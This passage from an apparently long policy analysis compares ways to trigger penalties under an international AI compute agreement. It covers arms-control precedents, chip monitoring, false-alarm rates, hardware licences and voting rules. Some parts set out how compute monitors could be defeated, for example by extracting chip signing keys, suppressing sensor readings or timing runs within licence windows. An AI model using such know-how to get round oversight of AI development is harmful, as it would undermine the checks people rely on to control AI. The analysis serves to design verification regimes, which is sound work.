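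States also differed greatly in their ability to monitor one another. Some feared that countries with the best satellites and sensors would use their intelligence selectively against others, and wanted to exclude such intelligence as grounds for an inspection. The United States insisted on including it. A vote by other governments gives states with weaker monitoring some protection against an accuser whose evidence they cannot match.

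Governments knew how much power this judgement carried and fought over who would exercise it. The Acronym Institute reports that the main political dispute over the new organisation was about seats on its Executive Council. The countries with nuclear weapons wanted guaranteed seats, while Japan and many developing countries opposed permanent ones. Governments would have had much less reason to fight over seats if a reading from the network had settled each case.

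The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty punishes misuse of inspection requests more firmly than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. According to the text published by the CTBTO, the organisation that prepares for the treaty's operation, the Executive Council can suspend an abusive requester's rights to request inspections and to serve on the Council. Violating the treaty's ban on nuclear tests carries no automatic penalty. As under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the member states can suspend the violator's rights, recommend collective measures or refer the case to the United Nations.

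Even a nuclear explosion can be clearly detected only if it is large enough. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, although distant instruments would miss the weakest. In 1995 the Pentagon had argued for permitting nuclear explosions equivalent to up to 500 tons of TNT. Under that limit, fewer banned tests would have been too small to detect, but weapons research could have continued. Any numerical limit involves a similar trade-off between making violations easier to detect and allowing more of the activity.

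Germany and Sweden had also wanted to ban preparations for a test, but dropped the idea to help the conference agree on what the treaty would prohibit. Such a ban might have let inspectors stop a test before it happened. An explosion is much easier to prove than an intention to cause one, but by the time instruments record it, the violator has already learned what it wanted from the test.

### Deciding the cost and the waiver beforehand

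India and Pakistan announced their own tests, and North Korea's defenders did not deny its launches, so there was no dispute like the one over Iran that had occupied the IAEA's Board for years. But it was still unsettled who the penalties would hurt and who could lift them. American farmers did not want to lose a wheat sale, and China argued that an oil cut would hurt ordinary North Koreans.

An AI agreement could settle more of these questions beforehand. It could specify the amount and date of the penalty, so that nobody would have to negotiate them after the event and customs agencies could write their rules before anyone broke the agreement. It could also exempt chips for hospitals from the start. Otherwise the first exemptions would probably go to the exporters with the most influence, as they did in 1998.

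A penalty fixed in advance may no longer suit the circumstances when it takes effect. A cut agreed in 2017 would have taken effect in 2022 during an epidemic, when even some supporters of sanctions thought that halving the oil caps went too far. An emergency exception would help, as long as an ally of the violator could not declare the emergency alone.

The agreement would also need a waiver, since Congress had none in 1998 and soon created one. The 1999 version is a reasonable model because a new violation cancels the waiver. But Congress gave the power to waive penalties to a president whose other interests could outweigh the violation, as they did in September 2001. If several parties had to approve a waiver, one government could not trade it for help with an unrelated war, though a violator that had since fully complied might wait longer for relief.

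## Penalties tied to monitored compute

Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent, but a training run gives off no signal detectable at that distance. To tie penalties to measurements of AI development, the parties to an agreement would therefore have to put instruments inside data centres, on chips owned by the states and companies they distrust. If those measurements triggered penalties automatically, no government would have to accuse another, and no ally of the penalised state could vote to block the penalty.

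A reading from a compute monitor could trigger an inspection, sanctions or a shutdown of the chips. More harmful responses require more direct evidence of a violation, and most of the available instruments provide only indirect evidence.

### What the instruments measure

The simplest measurement is a count of chips. Inspectors could do this by visiting data centres, and could install cameras to check that no chips leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says this is possible immediately if states let the inspectors in. It recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025)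 proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would start with a unique identifier for every advanced chip and a shared registry, and later add enforcement features to the chips. Outsiders can already check part of this using satellite images and permits, from which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks the capacity and power demand of large sites.

Chips could also report their location. Servers in several places would send a chip a signal and time the reply, and a fast reply means the chip must be nearby. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the verification research warns that present chips are not built to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key.

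A count of a data centre's chips shows its capacity, but not how that capacity is being used. Power meters show how hard the chips are working, but it is much more difficult to tell from the meter whether they are training a model or serving customers, particularly if a state wants to confuse the inspectors. Inspectors can distinguish the two more easily if they get temporary access to the code and record what each kind of job looks like on the meter.

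Network traffic reveals more, because chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, describes devices that copy this traffic without interrupting it. Inspectors would receive a time stamp and a digital fingerprint of each message, but not its contents, and would later compare these with what the operator had declared. Taps on the lines that leave the building would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre. Taps between the chips would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5% and would probably have to sample the traffic because of its volume. Cankaya thinks the method is likely to work and notes that much of the hardware is already on sale, but nobody has settled how to manufacture secure taps in large numbers or how to rule out hidden messages.

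Signed usage records would come closest to metering FLOP. A secure processor next to each chip would attach a signed record to every intermediate result, stating how many operations went into it. Inspectors could add up these records to calculate the total for a finished model without seeing the model itself. Researchers are still developing this hardware. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a 2026 post by Amodo, a group that works on verification, describes a field that is building components and pilot systems.

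Finally, developers can declare their training runs. The UN brief points out that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight, but a declaration can be checked against the other measurements for discrepancies.

Inspectors can combine all these methods in an approach called compute accounting. The operator lists what every chip did, inspectors check the list, and the operator must then show that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden run. Ten thousand H100-equivalents provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At 40% of peak performance, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 of those hours, or just under 10%. Inspectors would therefore have to verify more than 90% of the chips' time to rule out a run of that size. With 100,000 chips, they would have to verify more than 99%.

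| Measurement | State in late 2026 | What it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts by inspectors | Usable now, with access | A penalty for undeclared or missing chips |
| Location signals from chips | Keys need better protection | A question |
| Power draw | Meters exist, but interpretation is unreliable | A question |
| Network taps | Parts on sale, full systems untested | An inspection |
| Signed usage records | In development | A penalty, if they survive hostile testing |
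| Declared training runs | Usable now | A penalty for a declared run above the cap |

Most measurements that could support a penalty today depend on people visiting a building or on the violator's admission. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* therefore argues that states don't need to wait for new hardware. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the leading companies, with read-only access to messages, code and the companies' own compute monitoring. This may well be the best way to verify an agreement signed soon, but an inspector's judgement would then trigger the penalty, rather than an automatic technical check.

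### Alarms that open an inspection

The mildest automatic consequence is an inspection. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 proposal from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recommend that an anomaly in compute use trigger one. They reached this recommendation after studying 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Inspectors employed by an international organisation use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states send to each other. The researchers therefore propose a Global AI Monitoring Network, which would collect power-grid data, semiconductor export data, cloud-use patterns, and readings that operators volunteer.

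Tying penalties to monitored compute is meant to avoid depending on a government that is willing to accuse another. Challenge inspections, which no party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested, tend to go unused when the suspect has a powerful patron. With an automatic alarm, no government has to reveal intelligence sources or risk retaliation. The suspect also loses less face by opening the building to inspectors, since an alarm isn't an accusation.

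The design is harder to misuse than an inspection on demand, though the proposal also allows such inspections. It may be easier to block, because a government that runs its own power grid could delay the data and an operator could stop volunteering readings. The agreement would have to treat a missing reading as an anomaly, or violators could stop reporting to avoid detection.

An anomaly is also a departure from a normal pattern, so a site that had trained forbidden models since it opened would show none. An innocent company that launched a popular product, however, might double its load overnight and be flagged. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of the triggers to later work, which is a large gap because calibration determines whether the alarms are useful.

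### How many alarms would be real

Nobody knows the real error rates, so the following figures are illustrative. Suppose an agency checks 1,000 data centres monthly, for a total of 12,000 checks a year, and one of those checks coincides with a real violation. The instruments catch a violation 90% of the time and raise a false alarm in 0.1% of the checks where nothing is wrong.

False alarms a year: 11,999 × 0.001 ≈ 12

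True alarms a year: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

Share of alarms that are real: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 12) ≈ 7%

If an instrument gives a false alarm once in a thousand checks, most of its alarms will be false, because there are thousands of checks where no violation has occurred for every one where it has. The share of alarms that are false drops quickly as the false-alarm rate falls, but rises if the agency checks more often.

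| Checks | False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | True alarms a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.1% | 12 | 0.9 | 7% |
| Monthly | 0.01% | 1.2 | 0.9 | 43% |
| Monthly | 0.001% | 0.12 | 0.9 | 88% |
| Daily | 0.001% | 3.65 | 0.9 | 20% |

The daily figure somewhat exaggerates the problem because it is based on each day's reading having an independent chance of error. A faulty sensor would be wrong every day until someone repaired it.

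Deterrence also makes the alarms less trustworthy. If the agreement worked so well that only one violation occurred every ten years, more than half of the alarms would be false, even with monthly checks and a false-alarm rate of 0.001%.

At the 0.1% rate, an alarm that triggers an inspection would cause 12 wasted visits a year across 1,000 sites. That is a modest burden, since the MIRI draft would allow 20 challenge visits a year to a single country. If the same alarm switched off the chips, it would cause about 13 wrongful shutdowns for every correct one. Governments that have to explain the shutdowns to hospitals and banks would not accept that ratio, although someone who expects an unchecked training run to kill everyone might. Those governments would probably disconnect the alarm after the second or third shutdown.

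A better approach is to use the inspection as a second test. If inspectors confirm 1% of the false alarms and 90% of the true ones, they confirm an average of 0.12 false cases and 0.81 true cases each year, so about 87% of confirmed cases are real. This works because inspectors look at different evidence, such as code and logs. A second sensor would help less if the same innocent job could trigger both. For example, a company that serves millions of customers from one site could produce both high power use and heavy network traffic.

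### Readings that start sanctions

Automatic sanctions need to depend on facts that require little interpretation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the "Pause Button" paper, suggests some in its discussion of the machines and components used to make chips. If a supplier did not declare a transfer, or its stock did not match the register, a regulator could deny it further components, restrict its exports and call for international sanctions. A chipmaker that exceeded its production quota or falsified its figures could lose its licence to manufacture.

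An inspector who finds 9,000 chips where the register lists 10,000 can report the shortfall without guessing anyone's intentions. Some discrepancies would be innocent, because chips fail and clerks make mistakes, so the agreement would need to allow a margin of perhaps 1% or 2% and a few days for an explanation. The EU has found it easier to fine a country for false statistics than for a deficit, and penalties for false chip registers might likewise be easier to impose.

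But these facts concern records and stock, and a state could keep both in order while training a forbidden model on declared chips. To penalize the training run, the parties would need usage records they all trusted. Until they have them, a reading that suggests training should lead to an inspection, and sanctions should follow only if the inspectors confirm the training or the owner refuses to let them in.

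Speed is a further problem. As an illustration, take a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of peak performance:

10,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

A computing site running at about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in the MIRI draft, in about 2.9 days. The last stage of the Iran snapback takes 30 days, long enough for ten such runs back to back. An agency that checked the site monthly might not notice a run until the model was finished. Daily checks would be frequent enough, but they would bring more false alarms.

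Even a sanction that started on the day of the reading would leave the violator's existing chips running, so it could only punish afterwards. A device that stops the chips is the only tripwire that could interrupt a three-day run.

### Chips that stop working

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes two ways to build the penalty into the hardware. With a FLOP cap, the hardware counts its own operations and halts when a run is about to exceed the authorised amount. With offline licensing, a chip receives a fixed amount of computation, and once that is used up, the owner has to apply to a national regulator or treaty body for more. Approval could be automatic in normal times, but the regulator could refuse if the chip had moved to a prohibited country or belonged to a banned owner.

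Regulators could introduce licensing sooner. According to the paper, engineers could probably add it to existing chips through a software update within a year, but it would be easy to tamper with. Tamper-proof FLOP caps would need redesigned chips or secure attachments, and several years of research.

A cap on each chip's computation cannot distinguish a large forbidden run from permitted work, because the run is split across many chips. If 10,000 chips perform 10²⁴ FLOP together, each contributes only 10²⁰. A chip serving customers at the same load also passes 10²⁰ after 2.9 days, so a cap low enough to stop the forbidden run would stop the permitted work at the same time. The hardware would need information about which chips were working on the same model, which the receipts in signed usage records are meant to provide.

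Licences avoid this difficulty by leaving the judgement to whoever renews them. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a version for future chips. Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, and each circuit would control an operation the chip cannot do without:

1. When the chip starts, every circuit has a usage allowance of zero.
2. The circuit generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, usually through the chip's owner.
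3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the number with a secret key. The signed number is the licence, and it works only once.
4. The circuit checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the circuit blocks the chip until a new licence arrives.

An intruder would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip, and the circuits would take up less than 1% of the chip's area. Petrie does not settle who should decide whether to approve, but suggests national regulators or the parties to an international agreement.

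The chips stop unless an authoriser acts to keep them running, so the authoriser can impose the penalty by doing nothing. The sanctions on Iran worked similarly, returning unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief.

Petrie recommends that licences last for days, so that a broken connection does not shut down a data centre before engineers can repair it. But a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents and a fresh three-day licence could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after the authoriser had decided not to renew. A one-day licence would let it finish only about a third of that run, but would cause more accidental shutdowns. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 40,000 chips, which takes 73 days, three extra days hardly matter. Licences are therefore much better suited to stopping very large runs than runs near the MIRI cap.

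The switch could also stop chips from running when no violation has occurred. A design flaw in the circuits could block legitimate work, and if someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would never run again. Petrie recommends storing several encrypted backups of the keys in different places. Designing and manufacturing the hardware would take years, and replacing the chips now in use would take even longer.

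### Giving each rival the other's switch

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 under a deal it calls Plan A. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains how the two countries would enforce the deal. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. China's data centres would be in Canada and would need the same messages from the United States. If one side detected a violation, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

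Forethought supports the basic logic of the plan but doubts that either government would use the switch. If China cut off American chips, the United States would cut off Chinese ones. The fear of retaliation that discourages a first attack under nuclear deterrence would here discourage enforcement. China would have to accept a certain and enormous loss to punish a violation that might already have succeeded, since the violator could have copied its new model elsewhere. In the condition for deterrence, p × q × L > G, the plan makes the penalty, L, huge, which lowers q, the chance that it is imposed.

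*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on an online forum, makes almost the opposite complaint, that the switch would be too tempting. If one economy depended less on AI chips than the other, its government could gain by shutting down both, whether or not anyone had cheated. The critique also notes that radar can show when a nuclear missile is in the air, while experts would disagree about whether a dangerous AI project had begun. The plan contains no procedure for settling such a disagreement before one side uses the switch. A co-author of the plan replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would accept a better proposal, and that even without one the plan is better than no deal.

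Both criticisms can be right. A government might hesitate to use the switch over a real but uncertain violation, yet still use it during a war over Taiwan. Although Plan A uses a technical device, it effectively lets a single party trigger the penalty, which is much harsher than the snapback's.

Forethought tentatively suggests that, as the stock of chips grew, the parties should program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres without human approval if they detected a violation. This would remove human hesitation, but every false alarm would cause an air strike. The table of alarms above suggests how low the error rate would have to be. The arrangement would also contradict Trump and Xi's November 2026 agreement on human control of military AI.

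### Who holds a technical trigger

Even when a tripwire triggers penalties automatically, people decide where to set the limit, who runs the sensors, who holds the keys and who updates the software. Each of these decisions could cause a wrongful trigger or block a valid one.

Any fixed limit on computation becomes outdated as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, as the MIRI drafters assume, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² after three years to hold ability constant. Ten thousand H100-equivalents could perform that much computation in under three hours. The cap would have to keep falling to catch increasingly dangerous models, but each reduction would also cover more ordinary work. Whoever set the new cap would therefore be deciding who was in breach.

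*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an expert panel regularly revise the limit. The panel could lower it whenever a new model matched the best existing performance with less computation. The EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to update its computation thresholds without the full approval of Parliament. An international panel would need to act with similar speed, but a panel under American influence could lower the limit while a Chinese company was halfway through an approved run. Applying new limits only to runs that have not started would prevent this, though it would let a few large runs finish.

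The body that sets compute limits may also control how chips run. *Article VII*, from If Anyone Builds It, would let the treaty's agency restrict how fast chips operate, how quickly they exchange data and how precisely they calculate, to distinguish permitted work from forbidden training. These are verification measures, but a company whose chips were slowed to half speed would experience that as a penalty, and the agency could impose it without finding a violation. The agency should have to give reasons for such restrictions and hear an appeal.

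Whoever runs the sensors controls what can trigger a penalty. A host country can suppress readings, as North Korea's suppliers can by leaving oil deliveries out of their reports, while a rival can invent readings or use the sensors to spy. In Cankaya's partial solution, the data centre's owner puts its own taps on the inspectors' taps, so it can see all the data they receive and challenge a false record. Two hostile governments could both rely on such a system without trusting each other, though each would still need engineers able to examine the equipment.

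Control of the keys matters most for licences. Petrie recommends that several independent parties sign together, which prevents a thief with one key from unlocking the chips. Baker and colleagues also want several parties to approve enforcement, but with a licence these two safeguards pull in opposite directions. The signatures keep the chips running, so the more of them a licence needs, the fewer parties it takes to impose the penalty. With five key holders, the possibilities are:

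| Signatures needed to renew | Fewest who can stop the chips by refusing | Fewest who can keep them running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

If all five must sign, any one of them can shut down a rival's data centres by doing nothing. If one signature is enough, a guilty state needs only one ally among the five, and that ally has an effective veto over the penalty. Three out of five is a reasonable compromise, provided that the accused and the accuser do not both need the same swing vote. The votes on Syria and Iran suggest that several holders would want to abstain, but a licence doesn't allow this, because not signing has the same effect as refusing.

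A software update can change how these penalties work without any amendment to the treaty. It might repair a security hole, or it might make the counter miss some operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that the governing body approve each update and that the design be published so every party can examine it. An accused state's ally on that body could then delay a repair it knew would expose a violation. Petrie avoids some of this problem by permanently wiring the authoriser's public key, which checks the signatures, into the chip. This prevents anyone from altering the key later, but it also prevents its replacement if a thief obtains the matching secret key. Petrie therefore recommends different keys for different batches of chips.

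The companies that design and make the chips come before all these people. China would have to believe that an American design made in Taiwan contained no extra switch, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese design. Petrie suggests that auditors take apart and photograph a random sample of finished chips. That could catch a change to the whole production line but might miss a change to a few shipments.

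### Chips without meters and meters that fail

A tripwire works only on hardware that carries it. About 99% of the computing capacity relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about Plan A, but the remaining 1% might still be large. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, 1% would be 200,000. A single government that gathered these and ran them together could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 15 days. This is a worst case, because in practice they would be scattered among many owners. But the remaining share is likely to grow once a treaty gives states a reason to hide chips.

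Older chips without security features cause a similar problem. Licences on new chips would restrict the countries that bought them but not those with large stocks of old ones. The parties could require owners to hand over old chips or keep them in monitored buildings, but inspectors would have to enforce that by counting the chips.

The simplest response to tampering with a monitored chip is for the hardware to disable itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions enclosures that destroy the chip if they detect an intrusion. An enclosure cannot distinguish sabotage from a clumsy repair or identify who interfered, and the chip's destruction cannot be reversed, whereas a European fine can be refunded. A government could also harm a rival without making a false accusation if its agents could trigger the enclosures on the rival's chips.

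It would be safer if a broken seal or a sensor that stops reporting triggered an inspection within a day, with the affected chips shut down but left intact. Inspectors could then restart them if the cause was innocent. The owner would lose a few days of computing, and any forbidden run would be paused during the inspection. An undeclared data centre would still have no meters to raise an alarm, so a government or whistleblower would have to make the accusation.

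## One suspected AI violation under each kind of trigger

The Nevada data centre that China suspected in the MIRI example can be used to compare the triggers. Suppose an agreement requires parties to declare any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP before it starts. The site has 40,000 H100-equivalents, which the United States has declared are serving customers. Network taps now show the constant data exchange typical of training. The United States says the operator is trying out a new way to serve a large model. If the chips are training, they have been doing so for ten days and will reach 10²⁶ FLOP in another 63.

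The penalty is the same under every trigger. The chips need a new licence every three days, and nobody renews it once the penalty starts. The licence holders are assumed to obey, so only the trigger can fail. This assumption is generous because the hardware does not exist yet. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that parties could not halt each other's AI development and that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

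### An agreement with fifteen members

With a single-party trigger, China notifies the other members and the site stops when its current licence runs out, at most three days later. The run would then be 18% complete. No other member can prevent this, so if the site was serving customers, they lose service because of a rival government's claim alone. A 30-day notice period, like the last stage of the Iran snapback, would give the United States time to invite inspectors.

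A verification body needs time to investigate. Suppose the United States has five days to reply, inspectors enter a day later and study code and logs for 14 days, and the body issues a binding finding five days after that. The site stops 28 days after the reading, with the run 52% complete. This schedule is optimistic, given that the IAEA's Director General took 453 days to report on Iran. Other members cannot overturn the finding, but the United States can keep the inspectors out unless refusal triggers the penalty. An innocent operator keeps its customers but has to show its code to foreigners.

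If the members vote on the inspectors' report within ten days, the site stops after 38 days, with the run 66% complete. A two-thirds majority is ten of the 15 votes, so the United States and five allies can block the penalty. Barring the United States from voting would not help China, because a two-thirds majority of the remaining 14 is still ten, and the five allies could block it on their own. A false accusation by China fails unless nine other governments support it.

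A reverse vote also takes 38 days, but its deadline is firmer because the penalty starts even if the members never meet. The United States needs ten votes to stop the penalty, including its own, so China needs only five other members to withhold theirs. This is hard on an innocent country, which has to persuade nine governments to take its side in public.

A tripwire works without China. When the network reading passes a set value, the licensing system withholds the next licence, and the site stops within three days. Members don't vote on the shutdown, but whoever controls the sensors or the software can prevent it. A false reading stops the site just as fast, and there is no accuser to withdraw the complaint.

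Even a timely shutdown may only delay the run. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training. After a shutdown at 66%, the American company could load the latest copy onto another 40,000 chips and finish in 25 days. To prevent this, the penalty would have to cover the country's other large data centres.

### An agreement between two

If the United States and China are the only parties, a two-thirds majority requires both votes, so the accused has a veto, as on the MIRI draft's Council. Under a reverse vote, it takes both votes to stop the penalty, so China can let it proceed by withholding its own. Excluding the accused from voting has the same effect. With two parties, any voting rule therefore either gives the accused a veto or lets the other party trigger the penalty alone.

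| Trigger | Who acts | Days to shutdown | Who can stop it: two parties | Who can stop it: 15 members | If the accusation is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single party | China | 3, or 33 with notice | Nobody | Nobody | The site stops on a rival's word |
| Binding finding | Inspectors | 28 | United States, by refusing access or blocking appointments | United States, by refusing access | The site keeps running, but inspectors see its code |
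| Two-thirds vote | Members, after an inspection | 38 | United States alone | United States and five allies | China needs nine other governments |
| Reverse vote | Members, after an inspection | 38 | Only both together | United States and nine others | With 15, the United States must win over nine governments; with two, the site stops on China's word |
| Tripwire | Sensors and licensing system | 3 | Whoever controls the sensors | Whoever controls the sensors | The site stops until someone corrects the reading |

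To break the tie, the two governments could each appoint one panel member and agree on a neutral chair, who would in effect decide every contested case. If they could not agree, an outsider would have to appoint the chair, as at the WTO. Both governments would put heavy pressure on the chair.

The injured country could also stop complying itself, without any procedure, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this response for a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both pause AI development, and if one learns in time that the other is secretly advancing, it resumes its own. Because computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years into it.

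In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating is worth its cost until month 18.9 if a country can respond to a finding immediately. With a one-month delay, it is worth its cost only until month 14.8, and with a two-month delay, until month 10.9. Each month of procedure after a finding shortens the workable life of the agreement by about four months. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but they show that a slow trigger also makes an agreement harder to sustain before anyone has cheated.

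The inspectors in this model never make a false finding. If they made one every 100 months on average, about 30% of 36-month pauses would include at least one, and the two countries could resume the race even though neither had cheated. The injured country may also be unwilling to carry out its threat to resume the race. In a version of the model where racing from the start carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting, and its threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

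### The chances of abuse and of blocking

Suppose that each party to an agreement with a single-party trigger has a 2% chance each year of using it in bad faith, independently of the others. With n parties, the chance of at least one such trigger in a year is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Parties | In one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 33% |
| 6 | 11% | 70% |
| 15 | 26% | 95% |
| 20 | 33% | 98% |

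The 2% is a guess. At that rate, the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention would make almost four bad-faith requests for challenge inspections a year, when in fact they have never requested one. But shutting down a rival's data centres would be worth much more to an accuser than inspecting a chemical plant. The parties' decisions also would not be independent, because a trade war could give several governments a motive in the same year.

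Similar arithmetic shows how often a vote would go wrong. In the Nevada case with 15 members, suppose China always supports the penalty, the United States always opposes it, and the other 13 decide independently. An ordinary vote imposes the penalty if at least ten members support it, while a reverse vote imposes it unless at least ten vote to stop it.

| Accusation and views of the other 13 | Penalty starts, ordinary vote | Penalty starts, reverse vote |
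|---|---|---|
| True; each has a 60% chance of supporting the penalty and 40% of opposing it | 35% | 97% |
| False; 20% support, 80% oppose | Under 0.1% | 10% |
| False; 20% support, 30% abstain, 50% oppose | Under 0.1% | 87% |

The ordinary vote blocks about two thirds of true accusations, even though most members tend to believe them. The reverse vote lets nearly all of these through, but it protects the innocent only if members are willing to vote. When 30% of members abstain, a false accusation that only a fifth of members support usually succeeds. The parties could require every member to vote, but a government could still avoid voting by sending nobody. Allies also tend to vote together, so the outcome depends more on who is accused than these figures suggest.

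### Buchanan and Tullock's trade-off

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave a general account of this choice in their 1962 book. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, available on Econlib, they ask what voting rule a group member would choose before knowing which decisions will come up. The member faces two costs. External costs are the harm it expects from decisions others make against its interests. They fall as more members have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because the member can then block any decision that would hurt it. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement. They rise as more members have to agree, and very steeply near unanimity, when every member can demand large concessions in return for its consent.

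If k members have to agree, the best rule is the k that minimises

external costs(k) + decision costs(k).

A wrongful trigger is an external cost, and a blocked trigger is a decision cost, because Buchanan and Tullock's decision costs include the value of agreements that a group fails to reach.

The single-party trigger matches the "any person rule", under which any member can order action on behalf of all. For example, suppose any resident of a town can have the street outside their home repaired at the taxpayers' expense. The town does too many repairs, because the person who orders one pays only a small part of the cost. A government has the same incentive to trigger penalties too often if it gains from a rival's shutdown while the rival's customers bear the disruption.

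They distinguish this rule from giving the decision to one named person, which they expect to cost the average member less. An AI verification body would be such a decider. A second chapter, Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*, adds that a single decider would be most efficient if only decision costs mattered, but might decide against a member's interests.

A simple example illustrates the risks of bad-faith accusations and missed violations. Suppose an accusation in the 15-member agreement needs the signatures of one, two or three governments. Each member has a 2% chance per year of being willing to sign in bad faith. If a great power really cheats, each of the other 14 has only a 10% chance of signing, because they fear retaliation.

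| Signatures needed | Yearly chance of enough bad-faith signatures | Chance that a true accusation gets enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 77% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 16% |

The best number of signatures depends on how much more harm a blocked trigger does than a wrongful one. If a great power has a 5% chance of cheating in a given year, one signature is the best of the three rules only when a blocked trigger does at least 13 times as much harm. Two are best when it does between about 2.5 and 13 times as much, and three when it does less than that. Governments that disagree about the danger of AI will therefore disagree about the voting rule. A government that thinks a secret training run could kill everyone would choose one signature, while a government that mainly fears commercial sabotage would choose three.

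Buchanan and Tullock also argue that a group should use different rules for different decisions. Members will want something close to unanimity where a decision could take away their property, and will accept agreement by fewer members where less is at stake. By this reasoning, a few governments could pause one data centre for a week, but shutting down all of a country's data centres would need the agreement of many more.

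The theory assumes that members don't know which side of future decisions they will be on, and its authors say it has little relevance to a group with predictable coalitions, one of which is already dominant. The United States and China know that they are the most likely targets of an AI penalty. Most other members could not carry out a forbidden run, so a strict rule would barely restrict them.

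Posner and Sykes apply similar reasoning to states. They argue that a larger supermajority makes decisions harder to reach but protects members better from exploitation, a point cited in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, they find all the major voting systems unsatisfactory, because it is hard to design one that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, suggest why unanimity is so common. No outside authority can force a sovereign state to accept a vote it has lost, so a voting rule lasts only if members prefer following it to ignoring it. In the Nevada case, the United States might therefore leave the agreement if a ten-vote majority outvoted it.

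### A ladder of responses

Each trigger fails in a different way, so the parties could use several in sequence, with weak evidence leading to mild measures. Technical papers offer limited help with this. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, examines only the hardware and leaves penalties to an agreement's institutions.

Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous evidence, in order of severity. The verifier first asks for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts. It can then investigate a particular site more intensively. Because an investigation is a burden on operators, this also gives them a reason to keep good records. If doubts remain, more people may inspect the declarations, and eventually the code. In extreme cases, the verifier can demand that some or all of the country's AI data centres switch off during the investigation. Finally, the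 parties can impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar sequence and allows complaints to start it. Closer scrutiny would follow unusual patterns of compute use, a missed report, a run above an agreed limit, or a credible report from a third party. A first violation would lead to mandatory correction and more monitoring. This suits a company that filed its reports late, but it suits the Nevada run less well, because once the model is finished, the only correction is to delete it, and nobody can prove that no copy remains.

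Only the mildest response has even a rough equivalent in current diplomacy, since the planned US-China incident channel could carry requests for clarification. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September 2026 summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

### What each safeguard adds and where it can fail

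In the Nevada case, the parties could start with a tripwire that opens an inspection and stops the suspected training for seven days. At the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, a week of 40,000 idle chips is worth

40,000 × 168 × $2 ≈ $13.4 million.

The parties could compensate an innocent operator for that from a common fund. They might also avoid a full shutdown. Baker and colleagues mention locking chips into fixed groups that are impractical for training. If operators could do this temporarily, many customers would keep their service. The new weakness is that a rival could cause harm without making an accusation. Its agents could tamper with a sensor every few weeks, and each pause would be too short and cheap to provoke a serious response.

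A verification body could then confirm or reject the alarm. With the illustrative error rates for monthly checks, this would leave 0.12 false findings a year and catch 81% of real violations, since the instruments and the inspectors each miss one in ten. But the body would take 25 days to reach a finding, and both governments would try to influence it. The United States could also delay the finding by disputing which logs the inspectors may see.

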